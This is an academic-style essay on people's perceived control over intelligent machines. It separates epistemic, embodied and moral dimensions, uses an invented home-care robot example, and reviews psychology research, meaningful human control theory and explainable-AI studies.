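# Perceived control over intelligent machines: its epistemic, embodied and moral dimensions

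## What it means to feel in control of a machine

Perceived control over an intelligent machine is a person's judgement of how far they could get the machine to do what they want. An intelligent machine here means a robot, vehicle or software system that selects some of its own actions or outputs, such as a car that changes lanes by itself or a program that ranks job applicants. People also judge their control over simpler tools, but they seldom need to think about it because a tool like a hammer does nothing unless they use it. Users of an intelligent machine have more to be unsure about. They may doubt whether they understand what it will do next (the epistemic dimension), whether they could stop it in time (the embodied dimension), or whether it will do what they think is right (the moral dimension).

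Two bodies of research on this subject developed largely separately. Psychologists have studied people's beliefs about control for some sixty years, mostly without considering machines. Starting in 2013, a debate about weapons raised a different question, which philosophers, lawyers and engineers then took up. They ask what kind of control over an autonomous system keeps some human responsible for what the system does. They call this meaningful human control, and it is not obvious how closely it is related to the feeling of being in control.

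An invented example helps to distinguish the two. Ruth is eighty and lives alone with a home-care robot that brings her medicine from a locked cabinet to her chair. She can send it by voice, steer it with a handheld remote and stop it with a red button on its front. Its software checks each request against her prescription and the time of her last dose, and the robot may withhold a dose. Whether Ruth controls this robot depends on how control is defined.

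### What control is

In *Elbow Room*, his 1984 book on free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defined control by saying that A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a training card for teams that develop AI tools for the UK Ministry of Defence, draws two requirements from this definition. The controller must intend the thing to behave in a certain way and must be able to make it behave that way.

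Neither wanting an outcome nor causing it is enough for control. If Ruth wants a second painkiller but the robot withholds it and she has no way around that, her wish gives her no control over the dispensing. A cat that walks across the remote may send the robot into the hallway, but it doesn't control the robot, because it doesn't want the robot to be anywhere. Dennett (2019) distinguishes causation from control more generally, with ballistic trajectories as one example. Someone who throws a ball causes its whole flight but cannot alter that flight once the ball has left their hand. Ruth would be in much the same position if she could send the robot off but never call it back.

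The word "normal" in the formula excuses the controller from impossible demands, so Ruth does not lack control merely because a wheeled robot cannot climb the stairs. The word "whichever" makes the formula stricter, because being able to choose between some of the robot's states is not enough. A reliable stop button lets Ruth choose between moving and halting, but not between dispensing and withholding. She can therefore control whether the robot moves, while the physician who sets the limits in its software may control whether it dispenses.

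Control also comes in degrees. *The contours of control*, a paper in the philosophy of action, measures it by how often an agent would succeed in carrying out an intention across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances, including some that never arise. These circumstances can be internal to the agent, such as fatigue, or external. A measure of Ruth's control over the robot would therefore have to include evenings when her hands shake as well as mornings when the floor is clear. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, calls control more robust the wider the range of conditions in which it holds. He adds that control can be indirect, as when a passenger controls a car's route by instructing a willing driver, and that different people may hold different parts of it. For example, a technician may understand the robot best, while Ruth is the only person near enough to stop it.

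*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, without mentioning a controlled thing. It excludes goals that come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and successes due entirely to chance. Both exclusions are useful additions to Dennett. But under this wider definition, Ruth could be in control of her medication because a neighbour will bring tablets whenever she rings, and still have almost no control over the robot. Dennett's definition, which relates a controller to a controlled thing, is therefore better suited to judgements about a particular machine.

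### Believing in control and having it

Actual control is the extent to which a person can make a machine do what they want. Perceived control is the person's judgement of that extent. In *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, Skinner (1996) sorted more than 100 control-related terms from psychology using a similar division between objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. In everyday speech, "feeling in control" can mean either perceived control, which is a considered opinion ("I could stop that robot if I had to"), or an experience a person has while steering.

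Ruth's perceived control and her actual control can each be high or low, so she could be in any of four situations.

- *High perceived, high actual.* Ruth presses the red button expecting the robot to halt, and it halts, today and on every other day.
- *High perceived, low actual.* At one minute to eight each morning Ruth says "fetch", and the robot sets off for her tablet. She believes that her voice sends it. In fact a timer does, and the microphone has been dead for weeks.
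- *Low perceived, high actual.* Ruth knows where the button is and can reach it, but she supposes that so clever a machine will do as it likes whatever she presses. The button works perfectly well.
- *Low perceived, low actual.* The robot withholds a painkiller. Ruth judges, correctly, that nothing she can say or press will release it.

In the third case, the robot has an unlabelled switch and Ruth does not know it is there. According to the training card, which follows Deane Baker's 2022 book on autonomous weapons, a user who is unaware of the switch does not have control, although another user who knew about it would have control of the same device. That seems right if actual control depends on what this person could bring about, rather than on what the hardware would let somebody do. Actual control therefore requires knowing how to act, but not confidence that the action will work. When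 Ruth distrusts a button she knows about, she lacks only that confidence. Her doubt still matters, because if she never presses the button, the robot will keep running just as it would without one.

The dead microphone shows how a mistaken belief about control can last. People find out how much control they have largely by trying, and a trial is informative only if the machine would have acted differently without their input. As long as the timer matches Ruth's wishes, every morning seems to confirm her belief. She will discover the fault the first day she wants the tablet at nine. Machines that usually do what their users want anyway may be especially likely to produce this error. Chin and colleagues say that one way people lose control to AI is that it can lull them into overestimating what their systems can do.

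Psychologists have paid far more attention to whether people believe they have control than to whether they actually have it. Haidt and Rodin read Skinner's guide as showing that research on control has assumed that people's beliefs about it are what really matter, and has concentrated on beliefs that people can consciously report. This may be a reasonable place to start when studying stress or mood, but it is not enough when the question is whether somebody can halt a machine.

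### Three older ideas from psychology

Three concepts from this literature come close enough to perceived control over a machine that writers can easily confuse them with it.

Julian Rotter introduced the concept of locus of control in a 1966 monograph. It is a person's general belief about what determines the outcomes they experience. People with an internal locus believe that what happens to them depends mainly on their own conduct, while people with an external locus attribute it to luck, fate or powerful others. Rotter measured this belief by asking respondents to choose, from pairs of statements, the one closer to their own view. Locus of control is a stable difference between people, so two people may expect different amounts of control over the same robot because they expect different amounts of control in general.

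But a general belief about control need not settle a particular judgement. Ruth may believe that she has made her own way in life and also that the robot does not respond to her. According to Simply Psychology's *Locus of Control*, Rotter stressed in 1975 that when a person has much direct experience of a situation, their belief about that situation tends to outweigh their general one. If so, locus of control should matter most in Ruth's first days with the robot and less after a year of pressing its buttons. Thompson and Schlehofer's *Perceived Control*, a guide for researchers on health behaviour, makes a matching distinction between questionnaires that measure an overall sense of personal control and those that measure control over a particular event that someone wants to bring about or avoid.

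Albert Bandura's 1977 concept of self-efficacy is more specific. It is the belief that one can carry out a given course of action, which Bandura distinguished from the expectation that the action will have a certain result. He argued that self-efficacy influences whether people attempt something and how long they persist. This belief is a large part of what a user needs. If Ruth doubts that her fingers can work the remote, she will probably leave it in the drawer.

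Self-efficacy is still only a part of perceived control. Skinner's guide also distinguishes the agents, means and ends of control. Ruth is the agent, the remote is her means, and the end is a robot standing by her chair with the right tablet. Self-efficacy concerns the step from Ruth to the remote. Perceived control over the robot also includes the step from the remote to the tablet, which depends on a machine that selects some of its own actions. Ruth can therefore be sure that she can give the command but unsure what the robot will do in response.

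The third idea is the illusion of control, which Ellen Langer defined in a 1975 paper as an expectation of personal success that is higher than the objective odds warrant. In one of her experiments, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others were given one, which made no difference to their chance of winning. When an experimenter later asked what they would sell the ticket for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. Langer proposed that features typical of skill situations, such as choice, familiarity and active involvement, lead people to treat a chance event as one they can influence. Intelligent machines have many such features. A settings menu, a greeting by name or a "fetch" command spoken into a dead microphone could all make people feel they have more influence than they do.

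Langer described an error, but perceived control over a machine may be accurate. It may also be too low, as when Ruth distrusts a working button. Overestimation is easy to identify in a lottery because actual control is zero. Ruth's actual control over the robot is usually above zero, so nobody can call her confidence an illusion without first finding out how often the robot does what she tells it. Thompson and Schlehofer make a related distinction for health between realistic control, which rests on action that protects a person or secures a goal, and unrealistic control, which has no tie to effective action.

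### Meaningful human control

The debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, began with demands for human control rather than with beliefs about it. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) credits the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 with bringing the phrase "meaningful human control" to prominence through reports and policy papers from 2013 onwards. Article 36 wanted international law to require such control over individual attacks. It argued that letting machines apply force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates, without understanding the situation, has no substantial control.

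Many states welcomed the phrase "meaningful human control" more readily than calls to ban autonomous weapons. Abbink and colleagues suggest that this was because the phrase left room for some autonomous functions in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and negotiators could use it without defining autonomy. Its use has since spread to self-driving cars, decision-support software and care robots. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, writes that the term now serves to specify what control must be like to prevent responsibility gaps, cases where nobody can be held morally responsible.

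Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, observed that policy-makers and designers agreed on the principle of meaningful human control but lacked a detailed theory of what it required. Their paper proposed one, based on an account of responsibility for ordinary actions by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, a person is responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia who sees a stranger in need of help outside, recognises the reason to go and still cannot leave the house fails the first test. Someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and adapt each test to this larger process. They regard both resulting conditions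 as necessary for meaningful human control.

They call the first condition tracking. The system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, however many layers of software lie between a person and the effects. The test is how the system would behave if things were different, an idea borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. They give the example of an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Ruth's robot could fail in the same way. If it brings the correct tablet every morning but would go on bringing it after her physician stopped the prescription, it is not tracking the physician's reasons, despite its good record.

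Under this condition, the reasons must be human, but they can be those of designers or lawmakers rather than those of the person using the machine. So when the robot withholds a dose that Ruth wants, it may be tracking her physician's reasons exactly. Tracking also does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. In their view, the weapon is under meaningful human control, which is why the commander is culpable.

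The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's conduct lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it and who understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Responsibility can be traced to an earlier decision, as with a drunk driver who may be incapable of responsible choice at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because they chose to drink. The condition fails if the two kinds of understanding are split between people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave the responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, the engineers of the robot in Ruth's flat might know that it misreads labels in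 dim light but assume that a visiting nurse checks the tablets, while the nurse knows that she answers for the tablets but believes that the robot never misreads a label. No one would then satisfy the condition, even though everyone had acted in good faith.

Tracking and tracing thus describe a whole arrangement of people, machine and rules, not how the user feels. If the robot responds to the right medical reasons, and a pharmacist understands it and accepts responsibility for it, both conditions can hold while Ruth feels powerless. They can also fail while she contentedly gives orders to a microphone that doesn't work, so her confidence is not evidence of what the software would do if her prescription changed.

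States of mind do enter the theory through tracing, which requires a human who understands the machine and their own responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go further in discussing military commanders, arguing that a system may fall outside meaningful human control if the commanders do not perceive its actions as their own, however strict their legal duties. Somebody's sense of ownership is therefore a requirement, although it need not be the user's, and it does nothing to secure tracking. The two philosophers also ask designers to gather psychological evidence on whether people such as the drivers of partly automated cars are able and motivated in practice to do what the design expects of them.

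## Three dimensions of perceived control and other ways to divide it

The epistemic, embodied and moral dimensions of perceived control separate the doubts Ruth might have about her robot. This division sorts research from several fields but is not an established psychological model, so it needs checking against divisions other researchers have proposed and against cases that might not fit it.

Perceived epistemic control is a person's judgement that they can understand, predict and check the machine. To assess it in Ruth, one could ask, "If the robot withheld a tablet, could you find out why?" Understanding, predicting and checking do not always go together. Ruth may know that the robot will come at eight, and be able to confirm from the packet that it has brought the right tablet, but have no idea how its software reads her prescription.

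The philosophy of science has a similar term, epistemic control. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts meaningful human control to research that relies on machine learning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were mainly interested in the moral side of control, whereas this paper is about knowledge. It treats epistemic control as a matter of degree, which increases as the research better satisfies two conditions. Because this standard applies to the research itself, scientists could fall well short of it and still have high perceived epistemic control if they felt sure that they understood their model.

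Perceived embodied control is the judgement that one's own actions can steer, correct or stop the machine. One could ask Ruth, "If the robot were rolling towards your foot, could you stop it in time?" "Embodied" refers to the person, who acts with a hand, foot or voice. The machine need not have a body, so a recruiter has perceived embodied control over software if she thinks she could overrule its ranking with a mouse click.

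In research on machines, "embodiment" usually means something else, the feeling that a device belongs to one's own body. *Beyond Task Performance* (2025), a paper on human-robot collaboration, measures this feeling separately from the sense of agency, the experience of causing an event through one's own action. It uses questions answered on a seven-point scale. One agency question reads "I have the feeling that I can control the movements of the machine," and one embodiment question reads "It feels as if the machine is part of my body." Ruth could agree with the first and find the second absurd. But the embodiment questions also ask whether people can operate the machine as easily as their arms and legs, which is partly a question about steering. And one of the agency questions asks whether the person's actions caused the machine's movements, though the cat on Ruth's remote could cause movements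 without controlling them.

Perceived moral control is a person's judgement that they can make the machine act according to their values and can answer for what it does. These two parts need separate questions because people may judge them differently. "Could you get the robot to keep your medicines private from visitors?" is about governing the machine, and "If the robot hurt a visitor, could you answer for it?" is about responsibility. Ruth's son, who signed the rental agreement, might accept that he has to answer for the robot but doubt that he could change how it behaves.

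Psychologists already have scales for many judgements related to perceived control. *The human-robot interaction scale database* lists scales for anthropomorphism, robot anxiety, mind perception and self-efficacy in human-robot interaction, among others. Many of these measure what people think a robot is like rather than what they think they can do with it. This difference is easiest to miss with moral control. According to HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024), the scale that Banks published in 2019 measures how far people attribute morality and agency to a machine. One of its two parts, dependency, covers the machine's reliance on programming or other human control. Dependency differs from perceived moral control because it leaves open which humans have the control. For example, Ruth may be convinced that the robot does only what people have programmed it to do,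 and also that none of those people would listen to her.

### Averill's three types

In a 1973 review of research on stress, the psychologist James Averill published an influential division of control into three types. Averill (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, complained that psychologists had used the concept of control very vaguely, and thought that people cited his review mainly because it offered a simple scheme for organising those uses. In this scheme, behavioural control is direct action on the environment, cognitive control is reducing uncertainty and imposing meaning on events, and decisional control is having a choice among alternative courses of action.

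Behavioural control matches the embodied dimension well, but cognitive control matches the epistemic dimension only in part. Averill counts a warning signal as a form of cognitive control, and a chime that sounded before the robot moved would help Ruth to predict it. But she might also impose meaning on the robot's behaviour by deciding that it withholds her painkillers because it is fond of her. This could make the refusals easier to bear without helping her to understand, predict or check anything. It makes sense to group warning signals with imposed meaning in research on stress, since both may calm people down, but it is safer to separate them in research on machines.

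Decisional control has no obvious place among the three dimensions. If Ruth could have a nurse visit instead, she would have a choice that she lacks when the robot is her only source of medicine, even though the robot is the same in both cases. Averill's types, in turn, don't cover values or responsibility.

Averill also reported that the types are not interchangeable and that their effects do not simply add up. One type can strengthen, cancel or even reverse the effect of another. For example, if Ruth cannot stop the robot from waking her at five, knowing about it in advance might only spoil her sleep. His evidence was about stress, so it does not settle how judgements about a machine combine, but it is a reason to be wary of adding a person's epistemic, embodied and moral scores into one total.

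### Van den Bosch's three components

Averill's scheme predates the debate on meaningful human control. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) start from that debate and propose three measurable components of such control for a person leading a team that includes AI agents. They tried out their measures in a simulation of hospital triage.

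- *Subjective control* is the control that the person experiences. The researchers suggest replaying critical moments to people afterwards and asking whether they had enough time to monitor the team, whether they had the relevant information and skills, and whether they were content with the decisions.
- *Normative control* is the control needed to make the team comply with norms from an outside authority, such as medical guidelines. A supervisor or an expert judges whether the team's decisions complied.
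- *Moral control* is the capacity to make the team act in line with one's own moral values. In the simulation, the researchers asked people about these values in advance and then scored each decision as consistent, inconsistent or unrelated.

The distinction between normative and moral control is useful because guidelines do not settle every case. Van den Bosch and colleagues imagine triage guidelines that favour younger patients over older ones and fitter patients over less fit ones. These do not determine whether a fit older patient should come before an unfit younger one, so the physician must rely on personal values. Norms and values can also conflict. When Ruth wants a second painkiller and the robot keeps to the medical limit, it follows a norm but goes against what she thinks is right. The moral dimension of perceived control concerns her own values, so a low rating from her would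 not be evidence that the robot had broken a rule.

Only one of the three components, subjective control, is a perception. Van den Bosch and colleagues measure the other two by what the team decided. They call compliance with guidelines a weak measure of normative control because a system might comply by coincidence. Their measure of moral control has the same problem, since an agent that happened to share a physician's priorities would score well even if the physician neither had nor felt any influence over it.

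The definitions of subjective and moral control also overlap. The paper links subjective control to the wish to keep the team from violating values that the person wants to secure, which is very close to its account of moral control. But the suggested interview questions are mostly about time, information and skill. In practice, subjective control covers much of the epistemic dimension and an overall judgment of the outcome, and nothing in the scheme separately measures whether people think they could step in and stop an agent. Van den Bosch and colleagues do not claim that the components are independent or complete. They expect all three to influence a person's thinking at the same time.

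### The four properties of a system under control

Tracking and tracing are abstract conditions, and engineers need something closer to a specification. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, derived from them four properties that a team can design for. The system that should have these properties includes people as well as software.

The first property is an explicit moral operational design domain. Car engineers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work, such as certain kinds of road and weather. The moral version adds the situations where the system ought to operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hammer, which a person can use as a weapon but ought to use only on nails. Ruth's robot may be able to carry any medicine in the cabinet, but its moral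 domain might exclude her husband's leftover morphine.

The second property is that the humans and the AI agents have appropriate and mutually compatible representations. Roughly, each must have a good enough picture of the situation and of the other. The third is that a person's responsibility is proportionate to their ability and authority to control the system, so a manufacturer could not fairly make Ruth responsible for dosing errors if only her physician can change the doses. The fourth is that explicit links connect the actions of the AI agents to the actions of humans who are aware of their moral responsibility.

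These are properties of an arrangement, but researchers can ask people whether they perceive them. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) asked drivers of a simulated, partly automated car. Three questions covered the second property. They asked whether the driver understood the car, whether the car seemed to understand the driver's intentions, and whether the two were working towards the same goal. The researchers assigned the statement "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" to the third property and a question about feeling responsible to the fourth. No question covered the moral domain.

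This translation loses part of the third property, which relates responsibility to control. A driver who reports little control might still be treated fairly if nobody holds them responsible. To see whether the property seems to hold, a researcher would have to compare the driver's answers about control and responsibility. Even then, the researcher would learn only how much responsibility the driver felt, which may differ from how much the law assigns.

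The table shows where each division comes closest to the three dimensions.

| Division | Epistemic | Embodied | Moral | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averill | Cognitive control, apart from comforting interpretations | Behavioural control | No counterpart | Values and responsibility |
| Van den Bosch and colleagues | Much of subjective control | No separate component | Moral control, measured from decisions | A separate judgement about steering and stopping |
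| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Second property, on the human side | Third property, as far as it concerns ability | First and fourth properties, and responsibility in the third | How much control people feel they have |
| Epistemic, embodied and moral dimensions | Understanding, predicting, checking | Steering, correcting, stopping | Governing by one's values, answering for results | Choice of whether to use the machine, compliance with outside norms, the machine's grasp of the person |

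Choice is probably the most serious omission from the three dimensions, since many people meet intelligent machines that somebody else has chosen for them. Marikyan, in *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control*, argues that research on the acceptance of autonomous technologies has conflated perceived loss of autonomy with perceived loss of personal control, and offers a scale that separates them. Someone could plausibly suffer one without the other. If Ruth's insurer pays for a robot but no longer for a nurse, she may feel she has lost a say in her own care even though the robot obeys her every command.

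Asking about control at several levels is one way to accommodate choice. Chin and colleagues observe that someone can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one, and that one party can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. Ruth might be unable to steer the robot round a chair but able to send it back to the supplier. Each of the three dimensions can therefore vary with the level, so a question such as "Could you stop the robot?" should specify whether "stop" means right now or for good.

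### Can one dimension occur without the others?

The three judgements are worth distinguishing because they do not always rise and fall together. The simplest example is a stop button on a machine that its user does not understand. Ruth's perceived embodied control over the robot is high because she has pressed the red button many times and is sure that it works. Her perceived epistemic control is low because she cannot say why the robot drives to the kitchen at three every afternoon, and her perceived moral control is low because she sees no way to make it more considerate when it moves.

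A person can also have perceived epistemic control alone. Suppose Ruth is in bed with the remote and the button both out of reach. She has read the manual, so she knows that the robot will not bring another painkiller before six, and she can check its log to confirm this. She can predict exactly what the robot will do, but she cannot move it or persuade it that the rule is cruel, as she thinks it is.

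Experimenters sometimes overlook the possibility that something can be predictable but not controllable. In *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, a study of when people consider a machine conscious, some participants read about a humanoid machine that was "predictable and thus controllable" and others about one that was unpredictable and thus uncontrollable. The word "thus" is a mistake, because people can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot control it. The wording also varies predictability and controllability together, so any difference between the two groups' answers could be due to either or both.

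Moral control alone is the hardest case to construct. Say that when the robot arrived, Ruth filled in a form about how she wanted to live with it, stating that it was never to wake her or discuss her medicines with her son. She believes that the robot follows these instructions and that she would have to answer for any trouble they caused, but she does not understand how it applies them and cannot steer or stop it. This is close to moral control alone, except that filling in the form itself steered the robot, if only once and in advance. If she had no way to instruct the robot, Ruth might still trust that it shared her values, but it would be odd to call that control. The governing half of moral control therefore seems to need at least a little embodied control. The answering half does not, since a care-home director can accept responsibility for a fleet of robots that she has never touched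 and does not understand.

The hiring system that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use as an example shows a similar separation in software. A program scores recorded video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice, and the employer sets the pass mark. The employer can move the mark to let more or fewer applicants through, but receives no explanation of any score. The employer also wants a more diverse workforce and considers the program less prone to discriminatory bias. This employer might therefore report a good deal of embodied and moral control but very little epistemic control. The moral confidence seems poorly founded, since the developers trained the program on current employees and their performance evaluations, and it may give applicants higher scores for resembling those employees.

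Such cases show that somebody could hold one judgement without another. Many questionnaires cannot measure how often people do so because they combine the dimensions from the start. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study in which people read about a legal decision made with AI, used a single index for whether a fictional human reviewer could influence, inspect, correct or override the decision. Inspecting is epistemic and overriding is embodied. The index's six questions had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.956, which means that people who agreed with one tended strongly to agree with the rest. But the stories had told them directly what the reviewer could do, as the study points out. If the reviewer in a story has all of these powers or none, answers about them will agree however different the powers are.

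### Is understanding a dimension or a precondition?

Some would object that understanding does not belong beside the other two dimensions because both depend on it. Ruth cannot use a stop button she does not know about, and even a familiar button helps little if she cannot tell when to press it. She also cannot make the robot respect her privacy if she does not know what it tells people. On this view, embodied and moral control are the real dimensions, and listing epistemic control as a third counts part of each twice.

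Work on meaningful human control gives this objection some support. Tracing already requires a human who understands the system. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, one expert held that there is no meaningful human control if the robot's operator has no way to learn that a situation is morally sensitive. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) treat epistemic justice, the fair treatment of people as knowers, as another condition of control.

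The objection is largely right about actual control. It is much weaker against a division of people's judgements about control, because people can believe they have an ability without believing they meet its preconditions, or without having thought about them. For example, a driver may be certain that he could take over from an automated car in an emergency but never have asked himself whether he would notice the emergency in time. Researchers should worry about such drivers, but they could not identify them if they left out questions about understanding on the grounds that control presupposes it.

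How much understanding a person needs, and of what kind, also depends on the purpose. To halt the robot, Ruth needs to know what the red button does. To protect her privacy, she needs to know what the robot records and who can ask for it. She may know the first and not the second, so understanding is not a single precondition that she either meets or fails. Understanding also depends on embodied control, since people learn how a machine works largely by pressing things and watching what happens. If being a precondition disqualified the epistemic dimension, it would count against the embodied one as well.

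Philosophers who write about responsibility already treat the two separately. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* summarises the traditional account, on which people are open to praise or blame only if they could control their actions (the control condition) and were aware of what they were bringing about (the epistemic condition). This supports asking about understanding separately, but it raises a different difficulty, because it treats awareness as a condition alongside control rather than as part of it. Dennett's definition has the same implication, since Ruth is not driving the robot into any state when she lies in bed correctly predicting that it will refuse her.

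The name "epistemic control" is therefore slightly misleading if it suggests that understanding a machine is one way of controlling it. The dimension still belongs because what Ruth thinks she could get the robot to do depends partly on whether she thinks she knows how it will respond. A high epistemic rating with low ratings on the other two should count as a report of feeling well informed and powerless. If she gives a high embodied rating and a low epistemic one, she should also be asked whether she would know when to press the button.

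## Epistemic control: judging that one understands the machine

People who say they understand a machine may mean that they know how it works, can predict what it will do, know what it is doing now, or can check what it has produced. Questionnaires often treat these judgements as one, but the judgements rest on different evidence, and someone who is right about one can be badly wrong about another.

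### Four ways to understand a robot

Knowing the mechanism means knowing how a machine's parts and software produce its behaviour. The engineer who wrote the dosing software for Ruth's robot has this knowledge, but when she is in her office she does not know whether the robot is in Ruth's kitchen or stuck under a table.

People can predict what a machine will do without that knowledge. Ruth would predict the robot's eight o'clock visits just as well if she wrongly believed that a person inside it read the clock.

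Knowing what the machine is doing now is different from knowing its routine or predicting its next action. If a display on the robot reads "checking prescription", Ruth knows what it is doing but not whether it will release the tablet. She may also be able to recite its whole evening routine but, on hearing a crash from the kitchen, be unable to tell which part it has reached. Judging the machine's present state matters a great deal for stopping it, because a person who cannot tell what it is doing cannot choose the right moment to step in.

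Checking requires an independent standard. A visiting nurse who has never seen the robot before can compare the tablet on its tray with the packet and the prescription. The engineer knows the software, but she could not tell whether the tablet was the right one without something similar to compare it with. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations should achieve under European data protection law, experts looked at charts showing how much each feature had influenced an automated decision. Some found the charts confusing, but one expert thought that customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation. Contesting a decision is easier than showing that it is wrong, but both can start from facts that the customer knows and the machine has missed.

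Ordinary language makes these judgements easy to confuse. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. If Ruth answers a questionnaire item on whether she knows how her robot works, she may likewise think of the remote and answer yes.

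### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they can explain how things work in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, explains their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower.

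People overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, found the same illusion about devices in second- and fourth-grade children. Ruth is therefore probably a better judge of whether she can operate the robot than of whether she knows how it selects a dose.

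Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarise four suggested reasons why people overestimate their understanding. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They take being able to name a system's parts for knowing how the parts work together. They find it hard to say what a complete explanation would contain, so an explanation is harder to check than the name of a capital city. Most also have little practice in explaining complex things. Ruth could easily make the second mistake about her robot, because she can point to its scanner, its arm and the lock on the cabinet without knowing what passes between them.

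People may rate their understanding lower the second time without having found a particular gap in their knowledge. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. If writing about snow makes people less sure that they understand zippers, some of the drop may come from greater caution or a stricter idea of what "understanding" means. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete and asks whether scientists therefore have illusions of understanding. Incompleteness alone does not seem enough for an illusion. Ruth is under one only if she thinks her account of the robot covers more than it does.

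### Do explanations of AI improve understanding or only the feeling of it?

Researchers in explainable AI build tools that show people why a system produced an output. Chromik and colleagues tested whether such tools create an illusion of explanatory depth. Their participants played private lenders on a fictional website, where a program estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven facts about the borrower. The program was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees.

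The explanations used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the factors that contributed to it. A table of 16 loan requests marked facts in red if they raised a borrower's predicted risk and in blue if they lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependants took seven percentage points off the average risk of 32%. Participants could sort the table, display new borrowers and invent their own.

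Chromik and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale at several stages. Of the participants, 107 were crowd workers who took part alone online, and a moderator guided the other 40 through the study.

| Stage | Crowd workers | Moderated group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | Not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
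| After writing down how the program works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

On the test, participants had to predict the program's output for new borrowers. The crowd workers got 2.66 of the eight questions right on average and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The crowd workers were more confident in their answers despite their lower score. Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly only in the moderated group, whose members spent about eleven minutes on it, compared with seven for the crowd workers. Apparently, having to explain something makes people less sure that they understand it only if they put effort into the explanation.

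The crowd workers' final rating was well below the one they had given before seeing any explanation. So they had overrated themselves from the start, and the explanations raised their rating by 0.42 points. Some of the increase may reflect extra time with the program, since there was no comparison group that continued without explanations.

The evidence that participants were wrong about what the scale described is also weaker than it looks. Level 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the borrower's features, which concerns mechanism, but for most of the test participants had to give the predicted risk to within a band of about 20 percentage points. Someone could know that credit history matters most and still miss the band. On average, answers were off by only a little more than one band, compared with 1.7 bands for guessing.

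Other experiments have found more specific mismatches between perceived and actual understanding. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results in which people felt that they understood explanations of the whole algorithm better than Shapley explanations, but scored higher on a test of understanding with the Shapley ones. The Shapley explanations also made people feel that they knew how to change a feature to get a different outcome, though their test scores for doing so were almost the same as without any explanation. This error is especially relevant to control. A rejected applicant may learn that her income counted against her without learning how much more she would have to earn, or whether any raise would be enough.

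*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) offers a smaller but starker example. Of 20 participants, 15 found questions about one case easier than questions about another, but none of those 15 answered the questions they found easier correctly. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), people judged systems that answer questions about pictures. The researchers expected explanations to reveal that the systems had trouble with colour. Although the systems' answers were wrong, people who saw explanations rated all of the systems' abilities higher, including colour recognition. These ratings were about the machine's competence rather than the user's understanding, but they still show that the explanations failed to help people notice what a system cannot do, which is one of the main purposes of an explanation.

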